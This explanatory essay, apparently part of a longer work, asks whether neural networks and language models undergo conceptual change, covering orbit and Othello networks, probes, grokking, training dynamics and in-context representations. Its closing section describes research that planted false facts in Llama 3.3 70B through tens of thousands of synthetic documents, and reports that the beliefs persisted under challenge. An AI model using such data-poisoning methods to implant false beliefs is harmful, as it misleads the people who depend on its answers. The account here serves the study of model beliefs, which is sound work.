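| What the learner does | Right, right, left (pad 2) | Right, stay (pad 2) | Right, stay, right (pad 3) | Right, right (pad 3) | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the frog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes by the number of calls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
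| Always answers 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes one mistake | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

R-IB measures how often a learner gives the same answer for the same state. D-IB measures how often it gives different answers for different states. Write m(x) for the learner's answer to a sequence x after it has trained on one of the tiny tasks, and φ(x) for the true state. Averaged over many tasks and pairs of sequences, the measures are:

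R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

In the table, two pairs of sequences end on the same pad and four pairs end on different pads. The learner that counts calls gives different answers to the two sequences in each same-pad pair, so its R-IB is 0. In two of the other four pairs, it gives both sequences the same answer, so its D-IB is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Both measures are necessary because a learner that always gives the same answer has a perfect R-IB.

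Two pads sometimes share an answer by chance, and then even a learner that follows the frog gives both the same number. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the averages so that a perfect score is 1.

Planets can be in infinitely many states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test for orbits. They created 100 tasks with 100 examples each and compared the network with a learner that had the true masses, velocities and positions. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, did no better.

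### Lily pads and Othello boards

Networks trained on the frog's calls did fairly well on rows of two or three lily pads, but their scores fell as the rows got longer. With five pads, a transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits the counting experiments, where recurrent networks also generalised better than transformers. Even so, every network's top prediction for the next call was always legal.

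The other test used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs. The networks received only lists of moves. After training on 20 million games, they almost always predicted a legal next move. However, the transformer's R-IB was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the same design without training on games. Its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62 after training.

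Part of the reason seems to be that the networks grouped boards by their legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for different boards that allowed the same next moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five designs showed a gap in this direction. A network that only has to predict moves can ignore differences between boards that don't affect the next move, much as someone who only has to predict an orbit can ignore forces.

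However, a network can score low on this test and still have learned a lot about the board. Training on games made the transformer much better at learning which colour had more discs, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96%. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores also do better on such tasks, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy, but they publish the correlations without their signs. The correlations are negative when recalculated from the published scores of all ten trained and untrained networks, so networks with better combined scores did worse. The 0.96 is so large because of one extreme network, but the correlation is still negative without it.

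The random numbers may explain this. Two boards that differ by a single disc usually have almost the same disc count, so expecting similar boards to have similar answers helps with counting discs, but it lowers D-IB when the answers are random. The orbit network's failure is more convincing than the Othello scores because the network also failed on real forces.

### Language models and unnamed forces

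Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not retrain these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. In each prompt, they listed 450 positions of a planet, gave the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked the model for a number at every position. They told the model that the planet was orbiting the sun, but they called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force.

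Most of the answers were poor, but that is not good evidence that the models lacked the relevant concept. They were trained on a great deal of text about Newton, and any of them could have stated his law. They failed to use the concept when they had to recognise an unnamed quantity from ten values and then apply the law to it.

Newer models can do better when they can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) puts language models in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one of its published examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. The model wrote down the correct law and worked out which of two unexplained properties produced the pull and which resisted it.

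Opus 4.7 was using the concept of force to interpret new evidence, since it did not just repeat the familiar inverse-square law. But it had inherited the concept, and even identified the law it found as the form gravity takes in two dimensions, a standard result in physics.

### Ellipses from a hundred positions, forces from two

The orbit network may have failed because of how it represented position, a more basic problem than its theory of motion. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that dividing space into bins had damaged its representation of position. Each bin starts training with its own random numbers, so the numbers for two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close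 together.

It had only partly done so. When Liu and colleagues used a probe to read the coordinates from the numbers the network had learned for each bin, they got an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as fuzzy clouds. In their simpler experiment with waves, a network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map when the number of bins doubled.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a "deal breaker" because calculating the force requires an accurate distance. Their claim is plausible but probably too strong. The network predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999, so its later layers must have had much better information about location than the bins alone provided.

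They then trained new networks that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Errors usually build up when such networks predict from their own predictions, so the researchers added small random errors to the training positions, which taught the networks to correct for them. They also simplified the data to a single planet orbiting a sun that never moved and always had the same mass.

Their most interesting experiment varied how many past positions a network could use. The table gives approximate R² values for a probe reading two kinds of information from inside the networks.

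| Past positions available | Shape and direction of the ellipse | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 |

The network limited to 100 positions encoded the ellipse almost perfectly, and the one limited to two positions encoded the force almost perfectly. Across networks with limits in between, the encoding shifted steadily from the force to the ellipse as the number of positions grew.

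Two positions are enough because of how acceleration works. Let r be the planet's position now, v its velocity, a its acceleration and Δt the time between observations. If Δt is short, then approximately:

next position = r + vΔt + ½a(Δt)²

previous position = r − vΔt + ½a(Δt)²

Adding the two equations removes the velocity, and rearranging the result gives:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × a

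The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the sun. Under Newton's law, the acceleration depends only on the current position and the sun's mass, so older positions add no information.

For example, suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1. Observations are 0.2 time units apart, as in Liu and colleagues' data. The planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.0199, 0.1987). The acceleration points towards the sun, so the last term subtracts 0.2² × 1 = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

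The approximation is much worse for a planet that passes very close to the sun. On the tightest and most elongated orbits in the data, the planet comes within 0.1 units of the sun and the last term reaches 4. A network given two positions would need a more complicated calculation for these orbits, although two exact positions still contain the information it needs.

The same formula suggests another reason why the original orbit network may not have learned about forces. In one week, the sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about 0.0145 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), which is about the width of one of Vafa and colleagues' bins (0.0143 units). At Saturn's distance, the bend is only about a hundredth of a bin. Rounding to the nearest bin would therefore hide most of the force's effect over two or three weekly observations. The six-month observations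 show a larger bend for the outer planets, but they are too far apart for the formula to work for the inner planets. Long stretches of each orbit were therefore a better basis for the network's predictions.

### When a probe finds force inside a network

Liu and colleagues call the network with two positions Newtonian because a probe can recover the force from its internal activity. The probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in that activity, with weights chosen to bring the sum as close as possible to the true force. An R² of 0.9 leaves 10% of the variation in the force unexplained, and 0.999 leaves 0.1%.

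The network with 100 positions also contained a good deal of information about force, so the two networks differ in degree. Liu and colleagues report each network's best result from any layer, which favours a high score for both. Because the sun's mass never changed, the force depended only on the planet's current position, which both networks received as input. The probe can only add up weighted numbers, so the networks must have transformed the position usefully. But they did not have to infer anything hidden, such as the mass of a star.

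A probe can also mislead because of what it learns during its own training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check for this in language models: researchers give words random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe does as well with the random labels as with the real ones, it may have memorised which word has which label.

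Even when a network contains the information, it may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in pictures. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represented the objects, but changing the activity there didn't affect the answer. In the middle layers, the probe found little information about the count, but changing the activity did affect the answer. Probes can therefore also miss activity that the network uses.

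Similarly, the features a probe uses to read a language model can have little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe that uses the internal activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true, and split the probe's signal into smaller features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Switching off an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and switching off random features changed 1%.

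This is also a reason for caution about *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning* (2025), which reports that ordinary language models develop internal activity correlated with energy when they read the path of a moving object. Their predictions improve at the same time, but both changes could occur without the models using energy to make the predictions.

Two years before the orbit study, Ziming Liu helped develop a stricter test. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers on sequences in which y = wx, with a different hidden w in each sequence. They looked for w inside each network, then changed the network's activity to represent w = 0.5 and checked whether its answers changed to match. The change worked fully in four networks and partly in five, but it failed in the other 16, although many of the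 networks clearly encoded w.

The same test would be easy to interpret for the orbit network with two positions. In the worked example, increasing the network's internal force by 10% should move the predicted position 0.004 units closer to the sun. Without such a result, the network meets only half of the criterion for an internal representation that causes the answers.

### Learning forces from a few labels

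Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used Vafa and colleagues' method to test whether a network can use the idea of force, by measuring how quickly it learns about forces. They used transformers trained on 100,000 simulated orbits, again with coordinates cut into bins. They gave each network 25 true forces from an orbit and tested it on 424 others.

They measured direction with the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A plain network averaged 0.337 across 16 tests, equivalent to an error of about 70 degrees. This is very poor, because the force always points from the planet to the star, and the network's input gives the positions of both.

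A better network had an average cosine of 0.544, or about 57 degrees off. It received positions relative to the star, and its original training also included predicting how its own internal activity would change as the planet moved. On the Earth's orbit, where Christou and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes, the extra training task raised the cosine from 0.56 to 0.86. Each network was trained only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

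If this network had acquired Newton's concept, other parts of its behaviour should have improved too. A force that always points towards the star cannot change a planet's angular momentum, which depends on its mass, distance from the star and sideways speed. But angular momentum drifted more in the network's predicted orbits after the extra training than without it (0.73 against 0.45 on Christou and colleagues' scale), even though the predicted positions were more accurate. The comparison is not exact, because the drift was measurable before the network had seen any force labels, but it gives no sign that related concepts changed together.

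### Why a network might keep its ellipses

None of these experiments showed a network switching from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces. Liu and colleagues trained two separate networks from scratch. The one given 100 positions learned ellipses, and the one given two positions learned forces.

The researchers also supplied the decisive idea themselves. They limited a network to the two most recent positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more. The conference summary of *From Kepler to Newton* describes this limit as one of a few simple assumptions that match the structure of the physical world. The limit contains no formula for gravity, but the idea that only the immediate past matters is a large part of what separates Newton's way of predicting an orbit from fitting an ellipse.

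The network with 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, probably because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a calculation from two. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it would not have pushed that network to change its method.

*Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu's blog post about the study, presents the original orbit network as another case of Kepler's theory. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from the newer networks, which had continuous coordinates and a much simpler solar system. The original network may have used a less orderly method.

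An ellipse is more than a surface regularity in the usual sense, because it describes an orbit compactly and correctly. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) argues that a network understands something when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. By this standard, a network that used the ellipse to predict orbits would understand them to some degree. Freeborn adds that such understanding is usually fragmented, made up of separate parts that work locally instead of a few general principles. This describes a network that has learned ellipses but not forces quite well.

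Liu expects more varied tasks to favour Newton's theory. A simple curve stops fitting when several bodies pull strongly on one another and their motion becomes chaotic, but the same law of force still applies. Newton's theory also explains the motion of cannonballs and the tides. When a network is trained only on one planet and a fixed sun, an ellipse always fits the data.

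## What reorganises inside a network during training

None of the orbit networks switched methods during training. Small networks trained on arithmetic, by contrast, first memorise the sums in their training data and much later begin to solve new sums by a general method. Researchers call this switch grokking.

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported a long delay between a network getting its practice problems right and solving new ones. The networks learned clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again from 0 once they reach a limit. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In the clearest case, a network learned division on a clock with 97 numbers and practised on half of the possible problems. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network got nearly all the practice problems right within 1,000 training steps. On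 the other half, it did little better than guessing for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known account of what changes inside such a network. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 numbers, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. After about 10,000 passes through these sums, it could do almost all the others.

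The finished network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. On a twelve-hour clock, each number n would sit at an angle of 30n degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is the position of 2. The network works with the sines and cosines of the angles and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

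cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 9 + 5, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer, 2, scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, consecutive numbers would be only about three degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network instead uses five circles with the numbers in different orders, so that consecutive numbers are far apart on most of them. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2.

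The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five circles from its calculation, and improved slightly when they removed everything else. The circles therefore count as an internal representation that causes the answers. The network's method also works on sums it was not trained on.

They then tracked the two methods separately by testing the network at each stage with only the circles and without them. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it gradually built the circles, but its results on new sums hardly changed. They jumped only afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. It probably lost them because of weight decay, a part of training that keeps shrinking a network's settings unless they help to reduce its errors. The circles give the right answers with smaller settings than memorising needs. These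 networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. When they had enough practice sums, they learned to generalise without the long delay.

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes grokking as a shift "from memorization to understanding". That is reasonable if understanding means having a general method, but it does not make grokking a conceptual change, which requires an earlier concept to revise. A child who blends weight and density has a way of answering questions about new objects that produces predictable mistakes, whereas a table of memorised sums gives no answer to a new sum. Unless someone finds a pattern in the wrong answers the network gives before it groks, the best description is that it acquired a concept where it had none.

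Networks also do not all end up with the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies of clock addition found different circuits in networks with different designs or training settings.

An orderly mechanism inside a network can look disorderly to someone who expects a different one. Researchers had concluded that networks multiply on a clock in a much messier way than they add, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess came from using an analysis designed for addition. A suitable analysis shows that the network converts multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 6 is 3³, 5 is 3⁵ and 2 is 3². Multiplying 6 by 5 can therefore be done by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁸. The powers repeat after every six, so 3⁸ is the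 same as 3², which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives 30, which is also 2 on this clock because it is 2 more than four sevens.

### When the jump comes from the score

A model's score can rise suddenly without any sudden change in the network. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo raised this objection to reports that large language models acquire abilities abruptly, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) explains. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its score goes from 11% to 35% to 90%. The model improved smoothly on each step, but the score makes it look as if it suddenly learned to solve the problem.

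This objection mostly doesn't apply to grokking. Measurements of the circles show that the general method grew gradually, so the change was less sudden than the jump in the score suggests. But the delay is real, because the same score was nearly perfect on practised sums while it was still poor on new ones. The evidence for a new method doesn't depend on the score, since it comes from inside the network.

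The objection is more damaging to the evidence for grokking in language models. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's prediction error on it became low and stayed low. They report that the model memorised different kinds of material at different times, and that its answers to related test questions improved only later, with longer delays for harder material.

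Li and colleagues' most striking charts show the model's accuracy on a group of test questions jumping long after its error on similar passages has levelled off. However, the researchers grouped questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly onwards. The model must have got every question in a group wrong at the checkpoint just before, or the question would have belonged to an earlier group. The group's accuracy therefore has to jump at that point, however gradually the model improved overall. "Memorised" is also a loose description, since the model read most passages only once. The researchers acknowledge that its error can become low on passages it has not yet read.

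The evidence about the model's internal activity does not depend on this grouping. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The routes that different passages took through the experts continued to become more alike after the model's error on those passages had levelled off. This suggests that the model was coming to process the passages in a shared way, but it does not show that the model had begun applying different concepts to them.

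### The same categories in a different layer

A network can also reorganise how it processes a concept without changing the concept. The clearest example is in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,049 words in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from classic psychology experiments. The paper grouped the words by how similar a model's internal activity was for each, then compared these groups with the human categories. On its agreement scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

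They applied this to 57 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B. Agreement rose from almost 0 to about 0.45, roughly 80% of its final value, in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. After that it improved slowly, but the layer where the groups matched best moved from 29 to 23. Shani and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was representing what it had learned in more efficient ways, and suggest that such reorganisation may explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly.

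If the same words are grouped together before and after the move from layer 29 to layer 23, no concept has split, merged or taken on a new core. The move is therefore not evidence of conceptual change, but it shows that a network can keep reorganising after its categories have mostly formed.

The early rise is harder to interpret, because a low score could mean either that the model had no categories yet or that it had orderly ones that differ from an adult's, as a young child's do for animals and plants. A total score can't distinguish the two, so researchers would have to check which words the model grouped together at early checkpoints and whether those groups formed a coherent system.

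The match with human categories was also shallow. People regard a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. In most of the 40 or more models that Shani and colleagues tested, the similarity between a word and the name of its category correlated only weakly with these judgements of typicality, with coefficients usually below 0.2.

### From word endings to grammatical classes

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) tried to identify what a model represents at each stage of training. They used a crosscoder, which breaks down the activity of several checkpoints into one shared list of simpler features, to see which features appear, persist or fade. They then estimated how much each feature helped the model match verbs with their subjects, as in "the dogs bark".

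The 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia chose the right verb about half the time after training on 128 million tokens, and more than 90% of the time after 4 billion. At 1 billion tokens, many of its useful features responded to particular words or parts of words, such as "woman" or the "-ans" in "vans". At 4 billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". By 286 billion, it had one for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance". Its accuracy had hardly changed since 4 billion tokens, so a scoring effect cannot explain this last change.

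Bayazit and colleagues also report that BLOOM, a multilingual model, merged language-specific features into shared ones. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap between the most useful features fell slightly at first, then rose well above its starting level. The overlap remained smaller for Hindi and Arabic, whose verbs agree in more complicated ways. This merging need not involve a change in concepts, even though it looks like coalescence, since an English speaker who learns that "chien" means "dog" keeps the same concept of a dog.

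The move from word endings to classes of noun is a better candidate, because a class of nouns covers words that share no ending. But Bayazit and colleagues studied only the middle layer of each model. In OLMo-7B, the categories moved towards the middle during training, so a feature that appears there late may have existed earlier in another layer. Running the same analysis on every layer would show whether it had. The researchers also named each feature after reading the text that activated it most, which they note is somewhat subjective.

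### Verb classes and single verbs

Researchers can study a model's predictions without having to ask which layer holds a concept. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) uses predictions to test two theories of how children learn verbs. In one, children first memorise how people use each verb and generalise later. In the other, they start with broad classes of verbs and learn the details afterwards.

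Jian and Manning compared 35 verbs of giving, such as "sell", with 36 verbs of motion, such as "walk". Both kinds can come before "to the", but a verb of giving usually leads to a recipient ("the family") and a verb of motion to a place ("the airport"). At 450 checkpoints of GPT-2 small, they measured how much the model's next-word predictions differed from verb to verb. The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ within a class. With a second pair of classes, represented by "speak with" and "spray with", differences between and within classes appeared at the same time. The model did not learn individual verbs first in either case.

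Fifty steps is a tiny part of a 400,000-step training run, and a statistical test that combines many verbs may detect differences between classes sooner than an average detects differences between individual verbs. But a program that only counted which words occurred near each verb showed differences between individual verbs first, so word counts alone don't explain the order in GPT-2. Jian and Manning also used a smooth measure, partly to avoid the scoring objection.

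Their result holds up against both objections, and it looks like differentiation because the model first treated the two classes alike and then separated them. As with weight and density in children, though, the model could have started with a blended concept or with no concept at all. Before the split, it may have ignored the verb and predicted whatever usually follows "to the". To show that it had a blended concept, researchers would need to find cases where the model applied one class's pattern when only the other's fits, such as sometimes predicting places after "sell to the".

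The model learned other parts of grammar in the same order in all three training runs. It first learned which verbs take an object, then the verb classes, and then sentences such as "the person that they sold the land to". Simpler constructions came first, as the criterion about precursors requires, but Jian and Manning point out that these constructions may also be more common in the training text.

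### Word form and word meaning

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) extends the comparison to meaning. The researchers tested checkpoints of several open models on pairs such as "I love books" and "I love book". The Pythia models began to assign the correct form a higher probability before they had been trained on 100 million pieces of text. The gap levelled off between 1 and 10 billion pieces, by which point the correct form was roughly 30 times as probable as the incorrect one. To track meaning, the researchers measured how closely a word's internal representation resembled its final one. These representations did not begin to settle until well after 1 billion pieces, and they levelled off after 100 billion.

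Shirin Abkenar and colleagues conclude that models learn word forms before meanings. But their second measure only shows when a representation stops changing, which isn't necessarily when the model has learned what the word means. A representation could keep changing long after its relations to other words were right. Agreement with human categories is a better measure of meaning, and it loosely supports the same conclusion. After 4 billion pieces of text, OLMo-7B barely agreed with those categories, whereas Pythia was already choosing the right verb more than 90% of the time. In the false-belief studies, too, a model learned grammar long before it could track beliefs.

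This order is evidence about precursors, but it doesn't show that either kind of knowledge replaced an earlier kind.

### Children learn words at an accelerating rate

If a learner's new concepts make the next ones easier to acquire, its learning should speed up. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) tested for this with records of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had filled in a checklist at least three times, marking the words their child could say.

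In Frank's model of this growth, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If children accumulated experience at a steady rate and each hour counted equally, κ would be 1. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Suppose that 20% of children say a certain word at 20 months. At 24 months they are 1.2 times as old, so with κ = 1 the share would rise to only 23%. With κ = 10.6, the odds grow by a factor of 1.2^10.6, or about 7, and the share rises to 63%.

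Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech addressed to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. The comparable figure for how quickly these models learned individual words was around 1, and it stayed there when he trained separate models on increasing amounts of speech. Each increase removed about the same proportion of the remaining error.

He proposes that the children's learning may accelerate because their memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and because they learn how to learn, using words and grammar they already know to work out new words. He thinks changes in how parents talk are a less likely cause, because parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging training text from simple to difficult has not helped language models.

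Only the second explanation has much to do with concepts, and the children's data fit both. The checklists also record what children say, so part of the acceleration may come from better control of speech. A language model's memory doesn't mature, so acceleration in a model would have been clearer evidence of learning to learn. Its absence suggests that what these models learned early did not make later words easier to learn. But Frank notes that models can develop the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, typically after training on far more data than children receive.

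### Rearranging words within a prompt

A prompt does not change a model's weights, but it can change how the model represents a word. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a four-by-four grid. They moved at random between neighbouring squares, recorded the word on each one, and gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list but not the grid.

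As the list got longer, the model's internal representations of the words formed a grid too, with neighbouring words close together. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at predicting a word that could come next. In another test, with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

The new arrangement did not always displace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the strongest pattern in the model's activity was still the ordinary week, and the scrambled order appeared as a weaker, separate pattern. Yet the model's predictions followed the scrambled order once the list was long enough. A person can similarly agree to use the names of the days as code words without changing their concept of Tuesday.

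A conceptual change should also affect how a learner handles other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the grids in four open models. After the list, they showed the models pairs of words that followed a rule, such as going from each word to the one two squares below it, and asked them to apply the rule to another word. On the smaller grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt stated the position of every word, so the rule was not the main difficulty. The grid in the models' activity also became less clear when the same words reappeared in the examples.

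OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, which can write out their reasoning, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when told the positions. Stronger models released since then may do better.

The new representations affect a model's answers, but mostly in the task that produced them, predicting the next word. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert", meaning that models do not use them, which is too strong for that task. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model lists that mixed two arrangements of words and found both arrangements in its activity at once. When they replaced activity in the late layers with activity from a list that followed one arrangement, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that arrangement. They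 conclude that the model works out the structure of the list and also copies pairs of words from it.

Lepori and colleagues suspect that having the new meanings available in earlier layers would help. If so, the move from layer 29 to layer 23 in OLMo-7B may have helped, because it left the model more layers in which to use its categories. The move would have made the same concepts more useful without replacing them.

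## Retraining a model on a different theory or on false facts

Researchers can also try to cause a change by training a finished model on text that contradicts what it has learned. If the model's concepts form a connected theory, changing one part should change whatever depends on it and leave the rest unchanged.

Suppose further training teaches a model that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of 350°F (about 175°C). Most directly, the model should now write 450°F in recipes. Less directly, its safety rules for a commercial bakery should allow for hotter ovens. Its repair budget for the bakery should also change, though this is less direct still, because hotter ovens wear out at a different rate. The boiling point it gives for water should stay the same. A model that has only learned to write "450" after "bake the cake at" would change only the recipe.

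Researchers who edit models' knowledge call such consequences ripple effects. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), when someone changes teams, facts that depend on the team must change but the person's nationality must not. Tests usually check a list of related facts drawn up in advance. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that these tests can miss unexpected damage elsewhere.

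Even a model that passed the whole cake test would not have undergone conceptual change, because it would still have the same concepts of a cake, an oven and a temperature. Ancient astronomers, by contrast, had a different concept of a planet. Ptolemy and his contemporaries counted the sun and moon as planets, because both move against the background stars, but did not count the Earth. Their word "planet" has no exact modern equivalent, which makes it a small case of incommensurability. Retraining a modern model on their books could have three outcomes.

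| Outcome | What the retrained model might do |
|---|---|
| New wording | Write about "wandering stars" but still have the Earth go round the sun |
| New beliefs in old concepts | Put the Earth at the centre but still count it as a planet |
| New concepts | Count the sun and moon as planets, leave out the Earth, and reason accordingly |

### Adults keep their old theories

People who learn a scientific theory do not fully lose the one they had before. *Bundles of Contradiction* (Shtulman and Lombrozo, 2016) reviews evidence that the old and new theories coexist and compete. Full replacement would therefore be too strict a standard for a model.

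Shtulman and Valcarcel asked college-educated adults to judge as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Some statements fit intuition, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and others conflicted with it, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth", which seems true but is false. In all ten subjects tested, from astronomy to fractions, adults were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. Science professors got more of these statements right than undergraduates did, but were no faster.

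Traces of childhood concepts remain even in the cases psychologists have studied most. Adults take longer to predict which of two objects will sink faster when they have to go by density than when they can go by size. When they mark where in a sandbox someone will look for an object that has since moved, their marks shift towards its real location, the same direction in which three-year-olds err. Like young children, many people with Alzheimer's disease say that the sun and clouds are alive but plants are not.

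Shtulman and Lombrozo admit that slow answers are indirect evidence, since either a whole old theory or only fragments of one could cause them. They think people keep old theories because these remain useful. For example, many people wrongly think of a thermostat as a valve that lets in more or less heat, but the idea often works well enough for heating a house.

A retrained model could therefore give some of its old answers and still have acquired a new concept. Shtulman and Lombrozo warn that inconsistent answers may come from two theories that are each coherent. But this explanation could fit almost any inconsistent model unless researchers can predict when the old answers will appear, as they can for people under time pressure.

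### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in language models, including the one about cakes. For each fact, they began with a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. Another language model used this description to write 40,000 short documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, using a separate copy for each fact.

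They then tested each copy on questions that varied in how closely they related to the fact. For the cakes, these included requests to write a program for a smart oven, describe a bakery's safety procedures and estimate its maintenance costs. They used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet to classify each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one, and left out answers it labelled ambiguous.

The planted facts usually shaped the models' answers, even to distantly related questions, so the training changed much more than their wording. A model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

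Applying the false fact to distant questions is weaker evidence that a model's belief has changed, because a model that had only read the fact in its prompt also did this. Similarly, a person who doesn't believe that cakes bake at 450°F can work out what would follow if they did.

The training documents may also have supplied some of the consequences. The original descriptions included implications of each fact, partly to settle questions such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on questions only distantly related to the fact. If the model already had a connected theory, learning the fact should have changed its answers to those questions too, even without varied documents. But the paraphrases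 may have taught the model only the wording, and not a belief that could affect its other answers.

### How planted beliefs hold up under challenge

Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. The trained models' answers hardly changed, whereas the prompted model often went back to the true answer. Most planted beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions.

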